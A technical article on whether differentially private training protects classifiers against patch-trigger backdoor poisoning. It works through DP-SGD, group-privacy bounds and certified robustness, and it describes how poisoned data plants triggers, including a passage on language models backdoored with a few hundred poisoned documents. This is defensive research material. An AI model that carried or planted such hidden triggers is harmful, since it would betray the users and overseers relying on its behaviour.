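# Does training with differential privacy protect a classifier against backdoor triggers?

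## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and patch-trigger backdoors

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm behaves almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in its data. Its output therefore reveals little about that person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006 for database queries, and engineers now also use DP to train neural networks on sensitive data.

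A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Attackers often do this by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is known as data poisoning. DP was not designed to prevent sabotage, but it limits how much any one training example, including a poisoned one, can change the trained model. Several researchers have therefore proposed training with DP as a defence.

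### The definition

A training algorithm M takes a dataset D and returns a model. M uses random numbers along the way, so two runs on the same data give two different models. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

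Neighbouring datasets differ in one example. S can be any property of the finished model, including one an attacker cares about, such as "this model labels that particular photograph a dog". *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) explains that the probabilities are only over the randomness of M, which comes from the initial weights, the choice of batches and the added noise. The inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, even if an adversary wrote all the examples the two share.

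The privacy budget is the value of ε for a whole training run, and a smaller budget means more privacy. At ε = 0 the data have no effect, so the model learns nothing. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so changing one example can raise an outcome's probability from 1% to at most about 2.7% (plus δ). At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the same change could raise an outcome's probability from 0.01% to about 30%. Budgets of that size are normal in deep learning. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, ε is usually below 1 for simple database statistics and at most 10 for neural networks.

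The term δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual advice is to keep it far below 1/n for n training examples, because an algorithm that exposed each record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition and would expose δn records on average. Abadi and colleagues use δ = 10⁻⁵, which is half of 1/n for a set of 50,000 images, so it is not far below 1/n.

Papers define "differ in one example" in more than one way, and the choice matters for poisoning. Abadi and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if one image-label pair is present in one and absent from the other. Other definitions allow one example to be replaced by another, which amounts to a removal plus an addition. *How to DP-fy ML* illustrates the difference with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. The same ε is therefore a roughly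 twice as strong guarantee under the replacement definition.

Most DP software computes ε for adding or removing a record, as Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Membership*. That ε applies directly to an attacker who adds a doctored copy of an image, but not to one who doctors an image already in the training set, which counts as a replacement. By the general theorem, an (ε, δ) guarantee for additions and removals implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacements, although a calculation specific to the algorithm gives a tighter bound. Pradhan and colleagues also swapped single records and tried to tell from the trained model which record had been used. In several settings, the measured leakage exceeded the add-or-remove ε but was consistent with the ε computed for replacements.

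### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes how the error changes with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. DP-SGD, in the version that Abadi and colleagues developed for deep networks, modifies this step.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters independently with probability q = L/N, so the batch size varies around L.
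2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, drawn independently for every weight, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
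6. Divide by L to get an average, and move the weights θ against it, scaled by the learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · (1/L) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise).

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the gradient sum by at most C (replacing one, by at most 2C), however unusual the example is. The noise is scaled to hide this change, so doubling C doubles both the largest possible change and the noise, without changing ε. The value of ε depends on σ, q, the number of steps and δ. Two models can therefore have the same ε even if one was clipped ten times harder, so an effect on a backdoor that is attributed to ε may be due to the clipping.

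If C is too small, the average of the clipped gradients may point in quite a different direction from the true gradient, and if C is too large, the noise overwhelms the gradient. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

A single step uses little of the privacy budget, partly because an example outside the batch cannot affect it. When ε is small, sampling multiplies the step's ε by roughly q. Privacy loss accumulates over the run, and the simplest theorem bounds it by adding up the ε of every step, which is safe but very pessimistic. Abadi and colleagues instead track the distribution of the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under D and under D′, and obtain a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they get ε ≈ 1.26 after 100 passes through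 the data (10,000 steps) and about twice that, 2.55, after 400 passes.

An older accounting theorem gives 9.34 and 24.22 for those same two runs. The models are identical, and the values differ only because the newer proof gives a tighter bound. A reported ε is an upper bound on how sensitive the training was, and it can be loose. It can also be too low. *How to DP-fy ML* warns that many practitioners shuffle their data and work through it in order, then report the lower ε that only random sampling would justify.

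### The patch-trigger attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the standard attack in *BadNets*. The trigger is a patch, a small fixed pattern of pixels stamped on an image. They first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. At test time, the attacker stamps the same mark on a new image.

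Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of stamped test images. Their error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. In a second experiment, with photographs of US traffic signs, a patch the size of a sticky note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

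A network readily learns the patch because the patch is the reliable clue to a poisoned image's label. If a stamped 7 is labelled 0, for example, its shape points to the wrong label. Amini, Li and Shu (2018) explain the attack this way in *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy*, lecture notes from a course by Aleksander Mądry. In their example, an attacker marks 100 randomly chosen MNIST images and relabels them "0", and the trained model then classifies 90% of marked test images as 0.

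Gu and colleagues consider a stronger attacker than the argument for DP as a defence does. In their setting, the user outsources all of the training to a party who may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. That party could leave out the clipping and the noise, which would remove any guarantee. The argument for DP assumes that the attacker controls some of the data and that an honest trainer runs DP-SGD as specified.

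Attacks also differ in which images they are meant to work on, and results from one design may not hold for another. In a one-class attack, the attacker stamps images from a single base class and gives them the label of a target class, for example labeling stop signs as speed limit signs. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) use this design in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* They choose two classes at random, put a 4×4 patch in the bottom right corner of half the base-class training images, and change those labels to the target class. The network can then learn to associate the target class with the patch in combination with base-class features. An attack on all classes, like the one in the lecture notes, stamps images of every kind and gives them all one target label, so the network has to learn to predict the target from the patch alone. Gu and colleagues also tested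 an "all-to-all" version with no single target class, in which a stamped digit i is labeled i + 1.

### When a low success rate means something

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. For a one-class attack, the test images come from the base class. For an attack on all classes, they should exclude images from the target class, since classifying a stamped 0 as 0 is correct and isn't evidence of a backdoor. If the 90% in the lecture notes includes real zeros, which make up about a tenth of MNIST, a model with no backdoor would score around 10% on the same measure.

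The ASR therefore needs to be compared with the baseline trigger response, which is the ASR of a model trained by the same algorithm on clean data. This baseline may not be near zero, because a patch can cover up something useful or resemble a feature of another class. Gu and colleagues came close to measuring it when they showed traffic signs stamped with triggers to a network trained on clean data. The network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. However, those figures count all errors, not just errors in favour of one target class.

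The other number a reader needs is clean accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. Suppose an attacker wants stamped cats to come out as dogs in a ten-class problem, and five models give these results (the figures are invented):

| Model | ASR | Baseline trigger response | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without privacy | 95% | 2% | 90% |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
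| Always answers "ship" | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Always answers "dog" | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Private and still useful | 12% | 10% | 75% |

ASR alone doesn't show whether a defence works. The model that always answers "ship" has the lowest ASR of the five because it has learned nothing, and the model that always answers "dog" has a perfect ASR without any backdoor. Only the last row describes a defence. That model still classifies most images correctly, and poisoning added two points to the rate at which it already confused cats and dogs.

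This is a practical concern with private training, because noise and clipping lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Abadi and colleagues reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, with an architecture that gets about 86% without privacy. On the harder ImageNet benchmark, *How to DP-fy ML* cites 32.4% at ε = 8 for the best private model trained without extra data, against 76.8% for the same model trained normally. Razmi and colleagues found that more noise generally lowered both accuracy and ASR. Oprea and Jagielski call the damage a defence does outside the attack's target "friendly fire", and say that any proposed defence should keep it low as well as reduce the attack's effect. They note that when a model gets an image wrong, it makes no difference to the user whether poisoning or privacy caused the error.

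### Poison count and poisoned fraction

Experimental papers tend to report the fraction of training data an attacker poisons, but the DP guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples. DP limits the effect of changing one example. For k changed examples, it implies only a weaker guarantee, group privacy, in which ε grows to kε regardless of the dataset's size. For example, an attacker who alters 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has poisoned 1% of the data. If the same 500 images were hidden among five million, the poisoned fraction would fall to 0.01%, but the guarantee would be just as weak for the same ε and δ.

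The fraction of poisoned images still affects what the network learns. With batches of about 500 images, poisoning 1% of the dataset puts an average of five poisoned images in each batch, while poisoning 0.01% puts one in about every twenty batches. An attack with a fixed number of poisoned images can therefore get weaker in practice as the dataset grows, even though the proven guarantee does not improve.

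Percentages can also mislead because papers do not always calculate them from the same total. The 50% in Razmi and colleagues' main experiments is a share of the base class, which on CIFAR-10 comes to 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. The 100 marked digits in the lecture notes are less than 0.2% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, but k is still 100.

Researchers disagree about whether private training is a defence against backdoors. Oprea and Jagielski argue that DP itself does not protect against poisoning and that other features of the training algorithms may explain the reported successes. Razmi and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD does mitigate backdoors, though how much depends on its settings. They could both be right, because whether the proof covers patch-trigger attacks with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples is a separate question from whether models trained with DP-SGD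 resist those attacks in practice.

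## What group privacy proves about a set of poisoned points

The DP guarantee covers one changed example, and the argument for DP as a defence extends it to k examples by applying it k times. Let D₀ be the clean training set and D_k the same set after an attacker has changed k examples. A chain of datasets D₀, D₁, D₂, … connects the two, and each dataset in the chain differs from the one before it in a single example. Let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model with some property S, such as "labels this stamped stop sign a speed-limit sign". DP applies to every link in the chain, so

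p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ,

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

and after k links

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + Δ, where Δ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the group-privacy lemma in the form that Oprea and Jagielski use. The datasets in the middle of the chain exist only for the proof, so nobody has to train on them.

The factors multiply, so at ε = 1, changing five examples can raise a probability by a factor of 148, and changing ten by a factor of about 22,000. The additive term, Δ, grows similarly because each additional change multiplies the accumulated total by e^ε and adds another δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Δ is 0.001% for one change, 0.09% for five and 13% for ten, and it first exceeds 100% at thirteen.

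The lemma holds for any k examples, even if the attacker coordinated them carefully. The attacker may know the whole training set, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn. If the trainer computed ε for adding or removing one record, altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so three altered images give k = 6.

### A lower limit on the attacker's cost

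Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the lemma into a theorem about poisoning. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost C, a number attached to every possible trained model, which the attacker wants to make small. It could be the distance between the model's weights and weights the attacker would prefer, or the model's error on a list of images that carry the attacker's labels. J is the average of C over the randomness of training. For a cost that is never negative, and with δ = 0, they prove

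J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof starts from the lemma, which implies that for any threshold a ≥ 0, the probability that the cost exceeds a under clean training is at most e^(kε) times the same probability under poisoned training. Because the cost is non-negative, its average is the integral of these probabilities over all a ≥ 0, so the average cost under clean training is also at most e^(kε) times the average under poisoned training.

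Therefore, no attacker can bring the expected cost to zero when δ = 0. Rearranging the inequality shows that an attacker has to change at least (1/ε) · ln τ examples, rounded up, to divide the cost by τ. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the minimum is 1, so the bound gives no useful protection.

Some attackers want to maximise a quantity, such as the model's error on certain inputs. Ma and colleagues treat this as minimising a cost J that is never positive. The inequality then becomes J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean), so the attacker's gain can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

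For δ above zero they need the cost to have a maximum size, C̄. The limit for non-negative costs is then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(clean) + C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)) − C̄δ/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Unlike the first limit, this one reaches zero at a finite k, so (ε, δ)-DP does not rule out a perfect attack by someone with enough poisoned points. If the clean cost is close to its maximum, the minimum k for a perfect attack at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is 13.

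Ma and colleagues also attacked private linear models to test how much of this protection holds in practice. They trained these models with objective perturbation or output perturbation rather than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the training loss before minimising it. Output perturbation trains as usual and then adds noise to the finished weights. The attack picks k training examples and then adjusts their features by gradient descent, calculating how each adjustment would change the trained model and therefore the cost. The selection method that generally worked best first adjusted every example, penalising the size of each change, and then picked the k that had changed most.

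In a test on 317 synthetic points in a plane, with ε = 0.1, poisoning ten points achieved little. The attacker wanted to push the model towards particular weights, and the attacker's loss, which is lower when the attack is more successful, was 3.43 with ten poisoned points and 1.20 with all 317. The loss fell as the number of poisoned points, k, rose from 20 to 100. A second test used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal, and the loss fell below 0.69 (ln 2), the value at which a logistic model is undecided, against both kinds of perturbation. In a third test, on 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, the attacker wanted a poor wine rated highly, and poisoning 100 of the wines substantially reduced the loss.

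In all of these tests the attacks fell short of the theoretical limit, and Ma and colleagues remark that DP seems to give a stronger defence than the theory predicts. They suggest this may be because the theorem uses only the DP property and ignores how the particular model learns, or because their attacks were too weak. The remark is less encouraging than it sounds, because almost any attack would fall short of the limit at these values of k. With k = 100, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of 22,000 at ε = 0.1 and by a factor of about 10⁴³ at ε = 1.

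### From attack cost to attack success rate

For a backdoor, the natural quantity is the ASR. Treating it as the attacker's gain (C = −ASR) turns the theorem into a ceiling on the ASR. Let b be the baseline trigger response, averaged over many runs of the same private algorithm on clean data. Then

expected ASR ≤ e^(kε) · b + Δ.

A second ceiling comes from the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, 1 − ASR, which is a non-negative cost:

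expected ASR ≤ 1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − b − Δ).

Both inequalities hold, so the lower of the two upper bounds applies. The first is tighter when k is small. As k grows, the first exceeds 100%, while the second stays just below 100% for a while longer. Researchers who certify individual predictions start from the same lemma but apply it to one test image at a time.

Suppose ε = 1, which is strict for a neural network, and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that a model trained privately on clean data assigns 1% of triggered images to the target class.

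| Poison count k | First ceiling | Second ceiling | Expected ASR is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 5 | over 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | over 100% | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| 13 | over 100% | over 100% | no limit |

With three poisoned examples, the bound limits the attack's average success rate on triggered images to at most a fifth. With four, the limit rises to a little over half. With five, the bound guarantees only that the attack fails on at least 0.7% of images, and with thirteen or more it guarantees nothing.

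At ε = 8, a normal budget in deep learning, the ceilings in the table would be almost useless even for one poisoned example. The first would be nearly 3,000 times the 1% baseline, which is far above 100%, and the second would be 99.97%. The baseline would have to be well under 0.03% for the guarantee to be useful against a single poisoned image.

### What sharper accounting gains

The lemma starts from a single pair (ε, δ) and ignores the many other pairs that any private training run also satisfies, some with a smaller ε and a larger δ. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the whole set of pairs by how low the two error rates can be at the same time for an observer who sees the trained model and guesses which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. Training satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if this guess is at least as hard as telling whether a single random number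 came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private.

For a group of k examples, μ becomes kμ. The translation into ASR is short. Take the observer's test to be "the model assigns this triggered image to the target class". Its false-alarm rate is then the baseline b, its rate of correct detection is the ASR, and

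expected ASR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The inequality holds for each image and also for the average over a test set, because the right-hand side is a concave function of b.

A formula in the same work converts between the two kinds of guarantee, and it gives μ ≈ 0.268 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With a 1% baseline, the ceiling on expected ASR is 6% at k = 3, 16% at k = 5, 64% at k = 10 and 99.9% at k = 20. The ceiling stays below 50% for up to eight poisoned points under Gaussian DP, compared with three under the plain lemma.

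The improvement comes from allowing a larger δ. For groups of k = 5, a run with μ = 0.268 satisfies (ε, δ) pairs with a tiny δ, but it also satisfies roughly (2.2, 0.07). A δ of 7% would be unacceptable as a privacy guarantee, but in a bound on ASR it adds only seven percentage points, and accepting it lowers the multiplier from 148 to about 9. The bound is then nine times the 1% baseline plus 7%, or 16%.

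These numbers assume that training is 0.268-Gaussian-DP, which a report of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ alone does not establish. The trainer needs the full set of (ε, δ) pairs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that existing software can already compute this set numerically for algorithms such as DP-SGD, and that it is then easy to find the smallest valid μ. That μ may be somewhat above 0.268.

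Another approach is to analyse DP-SGD for groups directly. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) starts from a single training step. With k = 5 and a sampling probability q of 0.01, 95% of steps contain none of the k examples. When j of them enter the batch, they shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most j times the clipping norm. The noisy sum therefore follows a mixture of normal distributions, one for each possible j, and an accounting program can combine these mixtures over the whole run. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) introduced this tool for a related family of private algorithms and suggested using it for groups.

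Ganesh compared this method with the usual one, which uses a slightly looser version of the lemma, for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With the usual method, ε grew exponentially with k because the lemma increases δ. Keeping the group's δ at 10⁻⁶ therefore requires a far smaller δ for one example, which gives a larger ε. For groups of nine or more examples with a noise multiplier of 1, the software Ganesh tested reported an infinite ε. When computed directly, ε stayed close to k times its value for one example, even where it had reached about 50.

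That improves the accounting a lot but helps defence only modestly, because the group's ε at the same δ cannot be less than k times the single-example ε. A bound that uses that δ therefore still contains a factor of at least e^(kε). To get a tighter upper bound on ASR, as in the example with k = 5, a defender has to compute all of the group's (ε, δ) pairs and choose the best one.

Better accounting is unlikely to improve the result much for DP-SGD in general. Ganesh shows that the result is exact for a contrived case in which the model has a single weight and an observer sees it after each step. At every step, all k examples have gradients of the maximum allowed size in the same direction, and every other example has a gradient of zero. Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate weights would help little or not at all for neural networks. Any stronger proof would need assumptions about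 the data or the model. Such assumptions could well hold for stamped photographs, whose gradients vary in direction and compete with those of thousands of clean images, but DP does not make these assumptions.

### How many points an attacker needs

Everything so far depends on k being small, and the attacker chooses k. *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, a 2017 blog post, raised this objection while proposing DP as a defence. It answered that if every record in a recommendation system belongs to a user account, and accounts are expensive to create, the attacker's budget limits k. The post also suggested using other methods, such as looking for suspicious patterns of account creation, to catch large groups of fake accounts, leaving only small groups to DP. But k could be large even in the post's own example. A film on Netflix had about 5,000 ratings on average, so 5,000 accounts, or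 1% of the service's 500,000 users, could drown out the honest ratings.

Patch-trigger experiments use far more than five poisoned images. Amini and colleagues describe an attack on MNIST that uses 100. With a 1% baseline and k = 100, the first ceiling is below 100% only if ε is below about 0.046. Razmi and colleagues use 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in their experiments, which would require an ε below 0.002.

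As a training set grows, a fixed number k of poisoned points makes up a smaller fraction of it. The best evidence on whether this weakens the attack comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

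The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but this made little difference. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

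None of these models was trained with differential privacy, and none was an image classifier. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, so 250 documents is not a minimum for backdoors in general, and a more complex behaviour might take more. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

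Even so, the result suggests that a guarantee should be stated in terms of k, the number of poisoned examples. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, k would grow into the millions for a large model, and no bound of this kind could remain useful. A requirement of a few hundred at least doesn't grow with the dataset. Larger datasets also lower ε if the batch size and number of steps stay the same, because each example enters a smaller share of the batches. A trainer with enough data could therefore in principle reduce ε while the attacker's k stayed the same.

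For k = 250 and a 1% baseline, however, the first ceiling drops below 100% only when ε is below about 0.018. Holding expected ASR to one half requires an ε of about 0.015 under the plain lemma and about 0.025 under Gaussian DP (with δ = 10⁻⁵). A budget of ε = 8 is more than 300 times larger than even the Gaussian DP value.

### What the ceiling is a multiple of

The baseline matters almost as much as k. If a private model trained on clean data already assigns 10% of triggered images to the target class, then at ε = 1 the lemma caps that rate at 27% with one poisoned example, 74% with two and 95.5% with three. Private training can raise the baseline, because noise and clipping make a model confuse more images. Adding noise to lower ε therefore reduces the factor by which poisoning can multiply the baseline, but may increase the baseline.

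The attacker also picks the trigger, and can look for a patch with a high baseline. A defender who does not know the patch cannot measure its baseline directly. For larger groups, the proof gives little protection even when the baseline is very low. In the running case of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with twelve poisoned examples and a baseline of zero, the δ term alone puts the ceiling at 95%.

DP limits the probabilities of the different models that training could produce, but a user has only one of them. An expected ASR of 20% could mean that every training run yields a model on which the trigger works 20% of the time, or that 80% of runs yield a clean model and the rest yield a complete backdoor. The bound on expected ASR doesn't distinguish between these cases.

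A defender can get a stronger guarantee from the lemma by applying it to a different event, such as "the finished model has an ASR above 50%". If private training on clean data never produces such a model, then training with five poisoned examples produces one with probability at most Δ, or 0.09%, compared with the 99.3% bound in the table. The table's bound is weaker because it relies only on an average baseline of 1%, which could mean that one clean run in a hundred produces a model that responds to the trigger every time.

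It is hard to show that clean training never, or almost never, has this result. If a defender trains 1,000 private models on clean data and finds none with an ASR above 50%, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The lemma multiplies this by 148, which gives a bound of 45% for poisoned training, while Gaussian DP gives 8%. The 8% bound might be useful, but it covers only five poisoned images and requires a thousand training runs on data known to be clean.

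The lemma compares two private models, one trained on poisoned data and the other on clean data. It does not establish whether a private model resists poisoning better than an ordinary one, which is what someone deciding whether to adopt DP wants to know. A private model that assigned every image to the target class would satisfy the inequality, because poisoning could not make it any worse. Oprea and Jagielski compared private and ordinary logistic regression and found the private models more vulnerable.

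### Reading a vacuous bound

An attack may still fail when the upper bound on its ASR reaches 100%. The lemma bounds the worst case over all sets of k examples and all private algorithms with the given ε and δ, and an attacker who stamps a patch on photographs may achieve a much lower ASR. At ε = 1 and k = 2,500, the guarantee is compatible with both an ASR of 2% and an ASR of 100%.

For the same reason, a backdoor that works with 2,500 poisoned images does not show that DP has failed or that the trainer computed ε wrongly. With a 1% baseline, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ASR of around 40% from three poisoned examples would contradict the guarantee, if averaged over enough training runs to rule out chance. If a private model resists 2,500 poisoned images, group privacy cannot be the explanation, because at that k it allows an ASR of 100%.

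## Certificates computed for trained private models

Group privacy limits how far k poisoned examples can shift the average result of training. For a particular test image, that limit is sometimes tight enough to prove that the poisoned examples cannot change the classifier's prediction. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

To compute a certificate, a defender runs the same private training algorithm many times on the same data, with fresh randomness each time. The defender then averages the resulting models' confidence scores for each class on the test image. Let F_A be the average for the top class, A, and F_B the average for the runner-up, B. The certificate applies to a classifier that predicts the class with the highest average.

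### The certification condition

The group-privacy lemma holds for average confidences as well as probabilities, since a confidence is also a number between 0 and 1. If F_A′ and F_B′ are the averages after an attacker has changed k examples, then

F_B′ ≤ e^(kε) · F_B + Δ and F_A′ ≥ e^(−kε) · (F_A − Δ),

with Δ as before. The answer must still be A if the lower limit on F_A′ is above the upper limit on F_B′. Writing out Δ and rearranging gives

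F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ > e^(2kε) · [F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ],

and therefore

k < (1/2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

Xie, Li and colleagues derived this condition in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2023). The condition includes the 2 because poisoning could lower A's average and raise B's at the same time.

Suppose F_A = 0.9, F_B = 0.05 and δ is negligible. The logarithm of 0.9/0.05 is 2.89, so k must be below 1.445/ε. The condition therefore certifies two points at ε = 0.5, one at ε = 1 and none above ε = 1.45. A more confident model can raise this number, but δ also limits it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the condition certifies at most six points, even if F_A = 1 and F_B = 0.

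The defender only has estimates of F_A and F_B, so a real certificate has to allow for sampling error. Xie and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(1/ψ)/(2O)) for O models and an error probability of ψ. With 1,000 models and ψ = 1%, the margin is 0.048, which changes the averages in the example to 0.852 and 0.098. The certificate still covers two points at ε = 0.5 and one at ε = 1. With 100 models the margin is 0.152, and the certificate covers one point at ε = 0.5 and none at ε = 1.

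The same lemma can give a slightly stronger certificate than this condition does. A defender can bound the average total confidence in all classes other than A, which is 0.1 in the example, instead of bounding F_A′ directly. At ε = 0.5, three poisoned points can raise that total to at most 0.45, so F_A′ is at least 0.55, while F_B′ is at most 0.22. The example therefore supports a certificate for three points at this ε, one more than the condition gives.

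The method remains valid even if the defender's data already contains poison. The DP guarantee is symmetric between neighbouring datasets, so a certificate computed on the defender's data covers every dataset within k changes of it. If the attacker changed at most k examples, the clean dataset is one of these, and training on it would have produced the same prediction.

### Certificates in federated learning

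Xie and colleagues worked with federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the users, who train it on their own data and return their updates for the server to average. They studied two kinds of privacy:

- With user-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in all of one user's data. The server clips each user's whole update and adds noise to the sum. Here k counts malicious users, who may poison their data or send any update they like.
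- With example-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one example, and every user runs DP-SGD locally. Here k counts poisoned examples, and the attacker has to follow the training procedure.

Most of the experiments used two-class tasks: telling the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST, airplanes from birds in CIFAR, and positive from negative tweets in the Sent140 dataset. There were 200 users for the user-level image experiments, 805 for the tweets and 10 for the example-level experiments. The CIFAR models started from a network trained without differential privacy on a related public dataset.

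For each task, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models at each of several values of ε to find which value gave the largest certified k. It was never the smallest ε, because lowering ε weakens the attacker but also adds noise that brings F_A and F_B closer together.

| Task | Privacy level | ε with the largest certified k | Clean accuracy at that ε | Clean accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
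| MNIST | User | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR | User | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Sent140 | User | 0.22 | about 55% | 64.3% |
| MNIST | Example | 0.36 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR | Example | 0.65 | 81.4% | 91.2% |

The CIFAR and Sent140 models that did best under user-level privacy were not much use as classifiers, since guessing would score about 50% on tasks like these. The MNIST models kept their accuracy. Their largest certified k under user-level privacy was about four users at ε = 0.63, although another passage gives about five at ε ≈ 0.4. Under example-level privacy, the largest certified k was about 12 poisoned images. By the researchers' count, five users could together hold about 1,250 poisoned images, so user-level privacy can cover many more poisoned images if they all come from a few users.

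Most test images have a smaller k than these maximum values, which mark the point at which the last image loses its certificate. The maximum values were also calculated as if the averages over 1,000 models were exact. With the 99% Hoeffding margins, F_A would be only 0.952 and F_B would be 0.048 even if the models agreed completely. Under the published condition, that limits k to four images instead of 12 at ε = 0.36, and to two users instead of four at ε = 0.63. Xie and colleagues also computed certificates with these margins and found that the largest k was generally smaller.

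Even at the same ε, the number of malicious users the certificate covered depended on the clipping method. Clipping each update to a fixed length gave a certificate against the largest number of malicious users on MNIST, while clipping to the median update length did better on CIFAR and Sent140. The certification condition depends on the training method only through ε, δ and the two averages, so a method that keeps the model more confident at the same ε gives a larger certificate.

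### Certified and measured robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the averaged classifier gets right and for which the certificate covers at least k changes. Xie and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of averaged private models under actual attacks on CIFAR. One was a backdoor attack triggered by a small triangle in the lower right corner, in which malicious users multiplied their updates by 100 to give them more weight. The others were label flipping, boosted in the same way, and two attacks that used optimisation to design harmful updates.

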